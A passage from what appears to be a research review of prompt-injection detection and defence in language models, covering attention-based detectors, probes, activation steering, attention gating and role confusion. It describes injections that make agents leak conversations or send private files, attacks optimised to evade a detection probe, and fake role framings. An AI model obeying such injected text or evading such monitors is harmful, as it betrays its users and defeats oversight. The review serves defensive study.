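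The exposure probe does not fit this account well. Like PIShield, it is a linear classifier on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and its training labels also marked whether an attack was present. Yet the two detectors ranked obeyed and ignored attacks in opposite orders. They were trained on examples from different sources, and Gupta and Tembey applied them at different layers. Whether a detector scores obeyed attacks above ignored ones may therefore depend on these choices as well as on the kind of signal it measures.

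### What the comparison leaves open

Gupta and Tembey compared obeyed and ignored attacks separately with benign prompts, but did not report an AUROC for obeyed against ignored attacks. It cannot be calculated from the two published figures. Suppose every obeyed attack scored higher than 95% of the benign prompts, while 69% of ignored attacks scored higher than all the benign prompts and obeyed attacks, and the other 31% scored lower than all of them. The two AUROCs would be 0.95 and 0.69, close to the Qwen results, but a random obeyed attack would outscore a random ignored one only 31% of the time.

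The average scores make such an extreme pattern unlikely. On Qwen, Attention Tracker's score averaged 0.808 for obeyed attacks and 0.475 for ignored ones. On Gemma, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522. The score therefore seems higher when the model obeys, although averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

A more serious problem is that the two groups contain different attacks, which may differ in goal, wording, length and position. Longer injections can receive more attention. Placing an instruction near the end of the content could raise both attention and obedience. The instruction would receive more attention if the selected heads favour recent text, and several placement experiments found that instructions placed there succeed more often.

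Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that ended with an added directive to carry out the embedded instruction. These versions account for 53 of the 800 obeyed attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The directive's late position may have raised their attention scores.

The published figures limit how much these replacements could matter, because an AUROC is the average share of benign prompts that each attack outscores. If every strengthened attack had outscored every benign prompt, the remaining obeyed attacks would still have an AUROC of 0.945 on Qwen and 0.808 on Gemma. The replacements also removed failed attacks from the ignored group. If all of those had outscored every benign prompt, restoring them would raise the ignored group's AUROC to only 0.704 on Qwen and 0.687 on Gemma. The appended directives could therefore explain at most about half of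 the gap between the obeyed and ignored groups on Gemma, and little of it on Qwen. Position could still have had an effect among the original attacks.

### Comparing obeyed attacks with ignored ones

*BASIS* makes the missing comparison. Qin and colleagues asked models to classify sentiment, translate, summarise and answer questions about a passage. Each injection told the model to output a particular string instead, so the researchers could use fixed rules to check whether the model had obeyed. They then trained two linear probes on the same attention ratios.

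The existence probe separated injected prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. When Qin and colleagues used its score to separate obeyed attacks from ignored ones, the AUROC was only 0.707. The breach probe, which they trained only on attacks labelled by outcome, reached 0.953. Attention weights therefore contained much more information about obedience than the existence probe's score did.

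The two probes relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about ten heads per task, while the breach probe used 100 to 300, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. In a summarisation example with Mistral Nemo, most of the existence probe's heads were in early layers, while the breach probe mainly used middle and late ones. It may be that a few heads respond to the arrival of an instruction, while obedience depends on a broader pattern later in the model.

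Attention Tracker selects attention heads that respond to the presence of injected text, and in these tests it behaved like a detector of presence rather than obedience. With the weakest of six prompt templates, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 attacks on the sentiment task, and Attention Tracker flagged all 322. *BASIS*, which blocks a prompt only if both probes flag it, blocked about 40 of those 322 and about 170 of the 178 attacks that the model obeyed.

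Position within the data cannot explain these results, because all the standard injections came after the original text. The templates are a possible confounder. The two strongest templates repeat the task after the data, which makes attacks less likely to succeed and also puts trusted tokens near the end, so a probe could partly predict obedience by identifying the template. However, the breach probe also works within the weakest template alone. It could still be distinguishing between the six attack types, if some succeed more often than others.

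An attack designed to evade the breach probe weakened the link between attention and obedience. In that setting, *BASIS* caught 94.0% of the standard attacks that the model obeyed, but only 73.3% of the obeyed attacks that Qin and colleagues had optimised against the probe. The optimised group contained only 45 obeyed attacks, but the drop suggests that a model can obey an injection without producing the usual attention pattern.

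*The Agent Knew* (2026) made a similar comparison in AgentDojo, using internal states instead of attention ratios. Its readout separated tool calls that obeyed an injection from calls by agents that had read an injection but did not obey it, with an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma-4 and 0.94 for gpt-oss. Because the readout scores a call the agent is making, it may detect a decision already made instead of the process that led to it.

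### Length and other shortcuts

A high AUROC can also come from features unrelated to the meaning of an injection. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, as the model worked through recorded web tasks. When an injection appeared as a banner on a screenshot, the probe distinguished attacked steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

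They then kept the banner's position, font and colour but changed what it contained:

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious banner from gibberish, so most of its apparent success came from detecting text in a banner. It did partly separate malicious instructions from harmless ones, so it may be somewhat sensitive to meaning. The test set had only 20 attacked tasks, and Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions.

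The same kind of probe scored only 0.705 on injections in a page's text and 0.771 on injections in a tool result. A classifier that used none of the model's internal states scored 1.000 in both cases. It used only the step number, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last of these reveals which prompts are clean, because the difference is zero for all of them. A perfect score on such a test therefore need not reflect any understanding of the injection, though this does not show that the probe relied on length. When Li and colleagues compared injections with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe tended to score the harmless text higher.

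Attention Tracker has a clearer problem with length. Zou and colleagues ran it on six collections of clean text. It flagged none of the prompts in the four short collections but 98–99% of those in the two long ones. PIShield, which was trained on texts of up to 10,000 words, flagged no more than 2% in any of the six. Attention Tracker also caught every injection in the long documents, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

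To check for shortcuts, Dong and colleagues tested their probe on new settings and on two other benchmarks, where the Qwen3-8B version reached an AUROC of 0.965. The probe is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised details of its training tasks, but it could still rely on a shortcut that all the benchmarks share, such as injected tool results being longer. Comparing obeyed attacks with ignored ones removes the difference between injected and clean text, but the two groups of attacks can still differ in length unless researchers match them.

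### Reconciling the results with AgentDojo

Kawasaki and Lee measured an average AUROC of only 0.57 for Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, far below the scores Gupta and Tembey found for obeyed attacks. This is partly because Kawasaki and Lee labelled their 51 samples by whether they contained an attack, so attacks that the model would have ignored also counted as positive. Gupta and Tembey's comparable scores, for all attacks together, were 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma.

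The labels alone do not explain the whole gap. Even if the models had ignored every AgentDojo attack, we would expect an AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.69, based on the results for ignored attacks. With so few samples, chance could account for some of the remaining difference, but the prompts also differed. Gupta and Tembey clearly separated a short trusted task from the external content and used the same layout for the benign prompts, while AgentDojo's tool results are long and structured. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also places injections inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, instead of adding them to the end of a tool's response.

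Gupta and Tembey also used much newer and larger models than Kawasaki and Lee. Both studies selected heads with the same kind of short synthetic attack, and those heads may transfer better to a short labelled prompt than to a bank statement. AttnDA, which uses every head, reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on similar samples. Attention can therefore carry a strong signal in agent tasks even when Attention Tracker's fixed set of heads misses it.

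A direct test would compare attention scores in AgentDojo runs where the model obeyed the attack with scores in runs where it ignored an attack of the same length and in the same position. It would also need to run each prompt several times, because attention at the last prompt token is fixed before the model starts to write. If the model obeys the attack in only some runs of the same prompt, the score can at best predict how often it will obey.

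## What happens when attention and internal states are changed

An attention score could predict obedience perfectly even if attention did not cause it. To test for a cause, researchers keep the prompt the same and change the model's attention weights, the output of whole heads, or the residual stream as the model runs. All three kinds of edit have changed whether models comply. However, weakening attention to untrusted text in every head also stops agents from doing their work, and some of the largest effects come from edits that do not set attention weights.

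### Attention weight and influence

Researchers questioned whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before they began studying prompt injection. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes experiments that erased parts of a model's internal representation, and reports that attention weights were only noisy predictors of which parts mattered.

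*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention explains a model's predictions depends on what counts as an explanation. It proposed four tests, such as comparing a model's attention with uniform weights and checking how much the weights vary between training runs. The alternative weights that preserved a model's predictions did badly on one of these tests, so the paper concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) added that the pattern of weights can itself carry information to later parts of a model, so a large weight on a comma need not mean that the comma matters.

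In the four-token example, different attention weights can give the same output. "This" and the colon have the same value vector, (0, 1), so moving all of the colon's attention to "this" would change two of the four weights but not the head's output. A token with a large weight can also contribute little, as "Summarise" does in that example and as attention sinks often do in real models.

### Four ways to change a running model

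Attention knockout stops a head from attending to a stretch of text by setting that text's attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. Attention steering is a milder change that adds a constant b to the scores, which multiplies each affected token's weight by e^b before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. Similarly, Yu, Jiang and colleagues doubled the attention on a key-value pair in the middle of a list, which made the model better at retrieving it.

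Head ablation removes an attention head's output or replaces it with something uninformative. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the head's output at every token with its average over all tokens, which removes what is specific to each token but keeps the output at a typical size. State patching copies the residual stream at a chosen layer and token from one run into another.

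Here is what the first three do to the head in the four-token example:

| Edit | Weight on "Summarise" | Weight on "rhyme" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.22 | (0.80, 0.17) |
| Block "rhyme" | 0.79 | 0 | (0.16, 0.21) |
| Lower the score of "rhyme" by 2 | 0.76 | 0.04 | (0.26, 0.20) |
| Block "Summarise" | 0 | 0.58 | (1.73, 0.42) |
| Remove the head's output | – | – | (0, 0) |

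Blocking "rhyme" reduces the output's first number by four fifths, although "rhyme" had only 22% of the attention. Blocking "Summarise" more than doubles that number, because most of the freed attention goes to "rhyme". A knockout therefore removes one piece of text and also increases the head's attention to the rest. A good control blocks other text that receives the same amount of attention.

A knockout can also miss the injected text's influence if it is applied too late. By the middle layers, attention has already copied part of the injected text's content into other tokens' states, just as the last token in the three-token model received some of token 1 through position 2. If blocking attention in late layers has no effect, earlier layers may already have passed the content on. State patching has a different weakness, since it transfers every difference between two runs, including any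 unrelated to the injection.

### Changing where heads read and what they write

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to injected text in Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking it in middle-to-late layers reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 in earlier layers and 3 in later ones. With so few cases, the difference could be partly due to chance.

Evidence from jailbreaks suggests that a model doesn't simply obey whatever text draws its attention. In a jailbreak, a user surrounds a harmful request with text meant to make the model comply. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started with 200 harmful requests and kept those that a model refused when they appeared alone. They then added surrounding text and measured how much the request's tokens attended to it, in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.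 The jailbreak text drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. They also could not separate the two outcomes by how evenly heads spread their attention or by how much of it went to the sink.

They also sampled 100 answers to a single jailbreak prompt. The model's attention within the prompt was the same each time, so the outcomes could diverge only once the model began to write. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, linear probes on the internal states of early response tokens could predict whether the answer would comply. The signal was much weaker in Mistral-7B, where one outcome was much more common than the other.

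Biasing attention scores had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance, even in attention heads that Gautam and colleagues had already found to matter. Scaling a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 also had weak and inconsistent effects. But removing the output of selected heads made the models comply much less often with harmful requests and barely changed their behaviour on harmless ones.

These heads clearly affect compliance, and their output may matter more than how their attention is divided. But halving a head's output had little effect, so complete removal may work partly by disrupting the model in a way that smaller edits do not.

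The attention result is also limited in scope. Gautam and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the request, while Attention Tracker measures it from the last token of the prompt. Gautam and colleagues also made many of their comparisons by layer, which could hide differences confined to particular heads, such as those the breach probe in *BASIS* relied on. Finally, a harmful request from a user triggers refusals that a planted request for rhyme would not.

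An attention head can write information that doesn't match the token it attends to. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) inserted a different name by editing models' internal states, without changing the text, and found heads that still attended to the true name but wrote the inserted one into the residual stream.

### Swapping the state before an action

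*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind on injected text. It edits the residual stream directly, and attention weights change only as a result. The experiments mainly used Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The researchers paired AgentDojo runs on Slack tasks. Both runs in a pair had the same user task and the same kind of tool output, but the agent obeyed the injection in one and resisted it in the other. The researchers replaced one run's residual stream state with the other's at a single layer, at the last token before the agent's next action, and let the model continue.

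The swap had its largest effect in layers 18 to 22. At layer 20, the attack success rates were:

| Run that received the edit | What replaced or changed its state | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted | State from the run that obeyed | 65.4% |
| Resisted | Random direction | 5.6% |
| Resisted | Random state from the same layer | 6.1% |
| Resisted | Swap at a token other than the last | 7.5% |
| Obeyed | State from the run that resisted | 15.2% |

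Swapping the state at one token in one layer was therefore enough to reverse most outcomes in both directions, and the controls show that merely disturbing the model was not. This does not show how the injected text produced that state. The next tool call may already be determined by this point in the run, in which case the swap transfers a decision already made. The swap also leaves every attention weight up to layer 20 unchanged. It can change attention in later layers only indirectly, because the new state produces new queries.

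Yu and colleagues then asked which part of the state matters. One candidate is the model's record of whether text is an instruction to carry out or data to process. A linear probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the link between quotation marks and data was reversed from training. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

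To see whether the model used this information, they took 100 pairs of requests, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. They moved only the part of the state that lay along the direction separating instructions from data, and checked whether the model switched tools:

| Layer | Switched after moving the instruction–data part | Switched after moving everything else |
|---|---|---|
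| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% |

A probe could detect the distinction well before layer 18, but editing it had almost no effect until that layer. So a probe's success at a layer is a poor guide to whether an edit there will work.

Both requests in each pair in this experiment were genuine instructions from the user, so they did not differ in whether they were instructions or data. If moving a state along this direction switches the model between two legitimate requests, the direction must carry more than that distinction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures sensitivity to the direction and does not isolate the role of the text. In a separate test on 240 attacked Slack runs, an edit along the direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%.

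### Pushing a state in one direction

A direction taken from the attacks themselves worked better. Yu and colleagues averaged the states from training runs in which the agent obeyed, subtracted the average from runs in which it resisted, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d. During a new run, they changed a state h as follows:

h ← h − λ × max(0, h·d − μ) × d

Here h·d is how far the state lies along the direction, μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. If μ is 3 and h·d is 5, an edit with λ = 1 returns h·d to 3. With λ = 32, the strength used in the 240-run tests, the edit pushes h·d to −59, far past the normal range.

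The edit lowered the attack success rate from 34.6% to 21.2% in Slack tasks and from 31.2% to 18.8% in workspace tasks, measured on 240 new runs from each suite. The success rate on tasks without an attack changed by less than two percentage points. Using a random direction instead had almost no effect.

In a separate set of 96 runs with a much higher attack success rate, they applied the edit at different tokens:

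| Token or tokens edited | Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Injected text | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| Random token in the context | 83.3% | 82.3% |

The random-token result is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula doesn't change states that measure below μ, so the edit may have left many of the random tokens unchanged.

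The result for the injected text is more informative about attention, because an edit to those tokens at layer 20 can affect the agent's next action only through attention in later layers. The edit's large effect suggests that attention heads were still using the injected text in the last third of the model, even though changing a single state at the final token could already reverse most outcomes by then.

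Longer runs support the same conclusion. When Yu and colleagues edited only the last token and moved the edit from layer 20 to layer 24, the attack success rate in runs that reached at least a third step rose from 38.6% to 84.1%, about as high as with no edit. Across all 96 runs, it rose from 31.3% to 54.2%, but editing the whole tool result at layer 24 kept it at 32.3%. Attention to the markers around the tool result rose from 0.31 to 0.45 between these layers. The model may have drawn on the unedited text again, though the attention measurement alone cannot establish that.

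As a defence, the method gave little protection against attacks in kinds of sources it was not trained on. A direction trained on simulated tool outputs cut the ASR there from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely changed it for attacks in Slack messages or an agent's stored memory. A fixed direction also did not help Llama against attacks adapted to the defence, where the ASR was 26.3% without the direction and 27.4% with it.

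*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reports better results from a related edit, which subtracts a learned direction from every token of every tool result as the model first reads it. On the two models tested most thoroughly, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 67–73% of cases without the defence and about a quarter as often with it. The defence was less reliable when the attacker changed only a detail in a legitimate action, such as the account number in a payment the user had requested, and stopped 13 of 18 such attacks. A probe could read the model's choice of detail only as the model wrote it, so the edit to the tool result may have had little to remove.

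### Turning down attention to untrusted text

Attention steering can also run permanently as a defence. The software around an agent knows which tokens came from a tool, so it can lower their attention scores without having to detect an attack. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tried this on GPT-OSS-20B by multiplying the attention to untrusted tokens by the same factor in every head, before the softmax rescaled the weights. They compared it with their own method, which learns a different factor for each head:

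| Factor for untrusted tokens | AgentDojo, ASR | AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn, ASR | AgentDyn, tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% | 24.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.09 in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| 0.04 in every head | under 0.4% | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Learned for each head | 1.1% | 59.6% | 3.9% | 45.9% |

The first three rows are some of the best evidence that attention to injected text helps cause models to obey it. Attacks succeeded less often as attention fell, even though the text and its position stayed the same. But the agents also completed fewer tasks, because they need to read tool results to do their work. The agent that finished only 2.7% of its tasks was safer mainly because it could not use what it read.

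The learned factors avoid most of this loss. On AgentDojo, they allowed about as many attacks as the uniform factor of 0.09, but the agent's task completion rate was nearly nine percentage points higher. Learning separate factors would not have helped if injected instructions and useful data depended equally on every head, so whether the model obeys injected text seems to depend on which heads attend to it as well as on how much attention it receives overall. Shilov and colleagues trained several versions with different settings, so the last row's figures for the two benchmarks may come from different versions.

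Each learned factor is a gate, σ(g), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies e to the power of the usual attention score. Its size depends on the head and on the labels of the token that attends and the token it attends to. Each token is labeled as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. In the four-token example, a gate of 0.1 on "rhyme" and 1 on the other tokens would lower the weight on "rhyme" from 0.22 to 0.03. Only the relative sizes of the gates matter, because the softmax cancels any factor that all tokens share.

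For Llama-3.3-70B, this adds 46,080 numbers to train, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Shilov and colleagues trained them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where the better answer followed the user and the worse one followed an injection. The effects on standard attacks and on ordinary work were:

| Benchmark | ASR, original | ASR, with gates | Tasks completed without attack, original | Tasks completed without attack, with gates |
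|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 23.1% | 0.9% | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn | 18.5% | 1.4% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| WASP, web tasks | 7.6% | 1.4% | 66.5% | 62.2% |

The gates almost eliminated these attacks, but on AgentDyn they also nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. On a test of general knowledge with five worked examples in the prompt, the gates reduced accuracy only slightly, from 56.3% to 54.8%. SecAlign, a defence that retrains much more of the model on the same kind of data, reduced it to 16.1%, often because the model answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

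Shilov and colleagues also trained attacking models to rewrite injections, using feedback from a particular target. The strongest of these attackers succeeded this often on 100 new goals:

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The attack success rates for the gates may be too low. An attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10% rate comes from an attacker trained against SecAlign. An automated attack with full access to the model's weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, though it needed about three times as much computing power as it did against the undefended model.

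Most gates in GPT-OSS reduced the share of attention going to untrusted text, but a minority increased it. To find out what this minority did, Shilov and colleagues asked the model to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11.0% of the injections. With only the attention-increasing gates switched on, it flagged 28.2%. With the complete set, it flagged 3.1%, so the full defence made the model less likely to warn the user that someone had tampered with an email. Every version obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections.

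The gates also rely on the software to label text correctly, and they treat all text with the same label alike. Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside text, such as the steps for installing a software package. A gate that weakens a planted command in a README would also weaken the installation steps.

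## Position as a sign of who is speaking

Shilov and colleagues' learned gates rely on software to label each token as trusted or untrusted. A model without such gates has to infer where text came from, and may do so partly from its position. Text near the start of the prompt may resemble a system message, and text in a conversational style a user's request. If the model follows text according to the role it infers, moving an injected instruction could change how likely the model is to follow it, even if the instruction receives the same amount of attention.

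Attention is still necessary on this account, because clues from the surrounding text can reach an instruction's tokens only through attention heads. But the amount of attention an instruction receives does not by itself determine whether the model obeys it. The model could give two instructions equal attention weights and obey only the one it represents as the user's.

### One instruction in three role slots

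In a May 2025 blog post also called *Where You Inject Matters*, Helia Estévez of the security company NCC Group put the same injected text in three slots of the chat template. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had to answer a question from supplied context, and the injected text was an instruction to leak the conversation through a link. In 100 runs per slot, the attack succeeded 86% of the time in the system slot, 92% in the assistant slot and 52% in the user slot.

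The user slot's rate is lower than the other two by far too much to be chance, but the six-point gap between the system and assistant slots could be chance. The assistant slot's high rate is still notable, because a model that ranked text by authority would not put its own earlier messages above the system prompt. A model may instead have learned to continue from whatever it represents as its own words. The test used one wording and one model, now old, and left out the tool slot, where an agent usually receives web pages. Estévez recommends keeping untrusted text in the user slot, though the attack worked there about half the time.

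### Reading the role from internal states

To test whether models infer roles from such clues, Ye and colleagues needed to measure the role a model assigns to text. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations would be misleading, because text inside user markers also sounds like a user, so the classifier could learn the style instead of the effect of the markers.

They therefore took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage inside the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's reasoning, its answer, and tool output. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model. They used these sequences to train role probes, linear classifiers that turn a token's internal state into a probability for each role. Because the same passages appeared under every role, the probes could not use words or topics to tell the roles apart. The training data also excluded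 the internal states of the markers, so the probes had to rely on the markers' effect on the passage.

In some chat templates the answer follows a block of reasoning, so a probe could learn to identify the answer by its later position. As a separate control for position, Ye and colleagues filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

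They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was 83% after they removed all the markers and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. In four open models, user-written text inside tool markers still had a user score of 76–88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%. They call this role confusion, meaning that the model represents text as coming from the role it resembles, even when the markers indicate another.

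The probes cannot show that a model's states no longer contain any information about the markers. Each probe measures how far a state lies along certain directions, and style and markers could affect the state in separate ways that overlap along those directions. A different classifier might still recover the true source.

### The system role and the first hundred tokens

Ye and colleagues then used the same probes to test the effect of position in gpt-oss-20b. They took 200 conversations, removed every role marker and shuffled the turns. At token 100 they inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly marked. The system score should jump at that point if markers determine the role, but follow the token index regardless of the markers if position does.

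The score on the system measure varied with the token index. It was close to 100% for unmarked chat at the very start, then fell almost steadily. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the unmarked text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its score dropped quickly over successive tokens.

This pattern probably comes from the model's training. The probes could not have learned it from their own training, in which each passage appeared at the same positions under every role. Prompts for gpt-oss always open with a system message, so an early position identifies system text as reliably as the marker does. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, since the model no longer recognizes the later sentences as system text.

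This result comes from a single model. Ye and colleagues note that training on system prompts differs greatly between models, and they leave testing others to future work. The prompt was also unnatural, with the system marker placed after 100 tokens of shuffled, unmarked chat. A model trained with the marker always at the start may handle this oddly, so the test may be weak evidence about well-formed prompts.

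### Role scores and obedience

A role score matters for security only if it is related to the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid a command in Wikipedia pages that an agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. The command told the agent to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 versions of the text framing it, some of which claimed that the command came from a particular role. They measured the user score on the command's own tokens before the model wrote anything.

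Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that declared the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A model could follow such declarations regardless of what it represents internally, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on both the user score and the declared role. With the declared role held fixed, a 0.1 increase in the user score still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4).

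They also tested instruction priority, meaning which instruction a model follows when the system prompt and the user disagree. For 160 such conflicts, they used gpt-oss-20b's internal states to predict whether the user's instruction would win. These were the results, on the same scale as AUROC:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of system score to user score | 0.74 |
| Average size of the internal states | 0.60 |
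| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels, as a control | 0.52 |

The role ratio therefore carries information that prompt length does not. It is a moderate predictor, and with 160 cases its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.82.

Gupta and Tembey's role probes provide a partial check on other models, Qwen and Gemma, where the probes detected obeyed attacks better than ignored ones. They trained the probes on 630 documents, again keeping the text the same under each role. They call this an exploratory adaptation because they measured the system score of text inside a user message instead of the user score of a tool result.

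### Whether the role is a cause

Mogford, who attacks AI systems professionally to find their weaknesses, tried to establish causation in a small replication on gpt-oss-20b, published on the forum LessWrong. The replication tested another of the paper's attacks, in which injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. Mogford found main results in the same direction as the paper's, then edited the model's internal states for 16 harmful requests, each written once to imitate the model's reasoning and once in plain wording.

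Pushing the states along the probe's reasoning direction changed the reasoning score but not the attack's success. The method was too weak for this result to count against the role account. Even when Mogford used a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones, success in the imitating version fell only from 75% to 62%. Replacing the injected text's states with those of the plain version cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it by as much.

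Mogford cites two findings as evidence against the role being the cause, but does not reach a conclusion. About 95% of the difference between the two versions' internal states lay outside the probe's role directions, and the score no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions are only downstream measurements of the role, so an edit along them need not change behaviour. The causal claim is based on the experiment with the fixed command. Economists use a similar method, called instrumental variables, when they cannot control a cause directly. They find something that shifts the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Here the framing would shift the perceived role, and the role would change obedience. The author argued that any other factor that explained the result would have to vary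 with real role markers, respond to false declarations and influence obedience, and that anything that did all three would amount to the role itself.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because attention might meet all three conditions. Real user markers may lead attention heads to attend more to the text inside them, and a false declaration could have the same effect. The two accounts may describe one process, since the key that determines how much attention a token receives is computed from the token's internal state. Measuring attention and role scores across the 212 framings would show whether the role score still predicts obedience when attention is equal.

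The failed steering is also weak evidence against the role account, since a direction that predicts a model's state well may do little to change its behaviour. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, trained three kinds of linear classifier to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system or the user when their instructions conflicted. The classifiers reached peak accuracies of 81–97%, but their directions were nearly unrelated to one another. On the four conflicts used for steering, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Steering with the average of the directions from four separate probes raised it to 53.0%.

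### Position as a learned shortcut

Even training meant to teach a model to distinguish roles can lead it to associate roles with positions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. They trained on about 2,300 harmless examples and used attacks only for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorising what attacks look like.

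The models first learned to recognise kinds of task, so their answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this but left a second shortcut, which depended on where the instruction appeared. In one test, the system prompt told Llama to check whether the user's text contained a password, while the user's text was written to make it begin its answer with a particular word. Llama resisted every time when the password instruction opened the system prompt, but less than half the time when the researchers put a few general sentences before it in the same prompt. In a related test, the same sentences did much less harm when they came after the instruction.

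The added sentences might have distracted the model by their meaning, so Wang and colleagues also tried inserting empty tokens. In another test, they changed only the position numbers in the model's positional encoding, as if the instruction began later. Both changes gradually weakened the instruction's influence. The model had apparently learned to privilege whatever was closest to the start and to treat everything after it equally. Wang and colleagues guess that attention sinks make the start of a text especially easy for models to mark, while role markers were rare in pretraining text.

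Their fix uses position as a deliberate signal of role. If the last system token has position number k, the first user token gets k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, where d is a gap of 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same. After fine-tuning on the first set of examples, before the swapped ones, the models resisted these shares of attacks:

| Attack collection | Llama, ordinary numbering | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary numbering | Gemma, with gap |
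|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped both models most against the extraction attacks and less against hijacking, which still succeeded 63% of the time against Llama and half the time against Gemma. Training the embeddings of the role markers made little difference. With the swapped examples included, the gap also made both models less sensitive to sentences placed before the instruction, and accuracy on ordinary password checks fell by at most two points.

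After training, the gap usually strengthened the trusted instruction, because the models could use the jump in numbering to tell the roles apart. Distance alone does not easily explain this result, since the gap puts the instruction further from the answer in the positional encoding, which should weaken the instruction's influence if models simply favour recent text. However, both models were small and trained on a narrow set of tasks, so deployed models may have learned different shortcuts.

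### Early authority and late influence

If early text looks like system text, it may seem odd that agents often obey an injected instruction more when it comes at the end of a document. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, help to explain this by varying position, chat role and written labels separately. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file, and used code to check which one each reply followed. Counting only replies that followed one of the instructions, the results ranged as follows within each family of models:

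| Outcome | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line, first in the system or developer message, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

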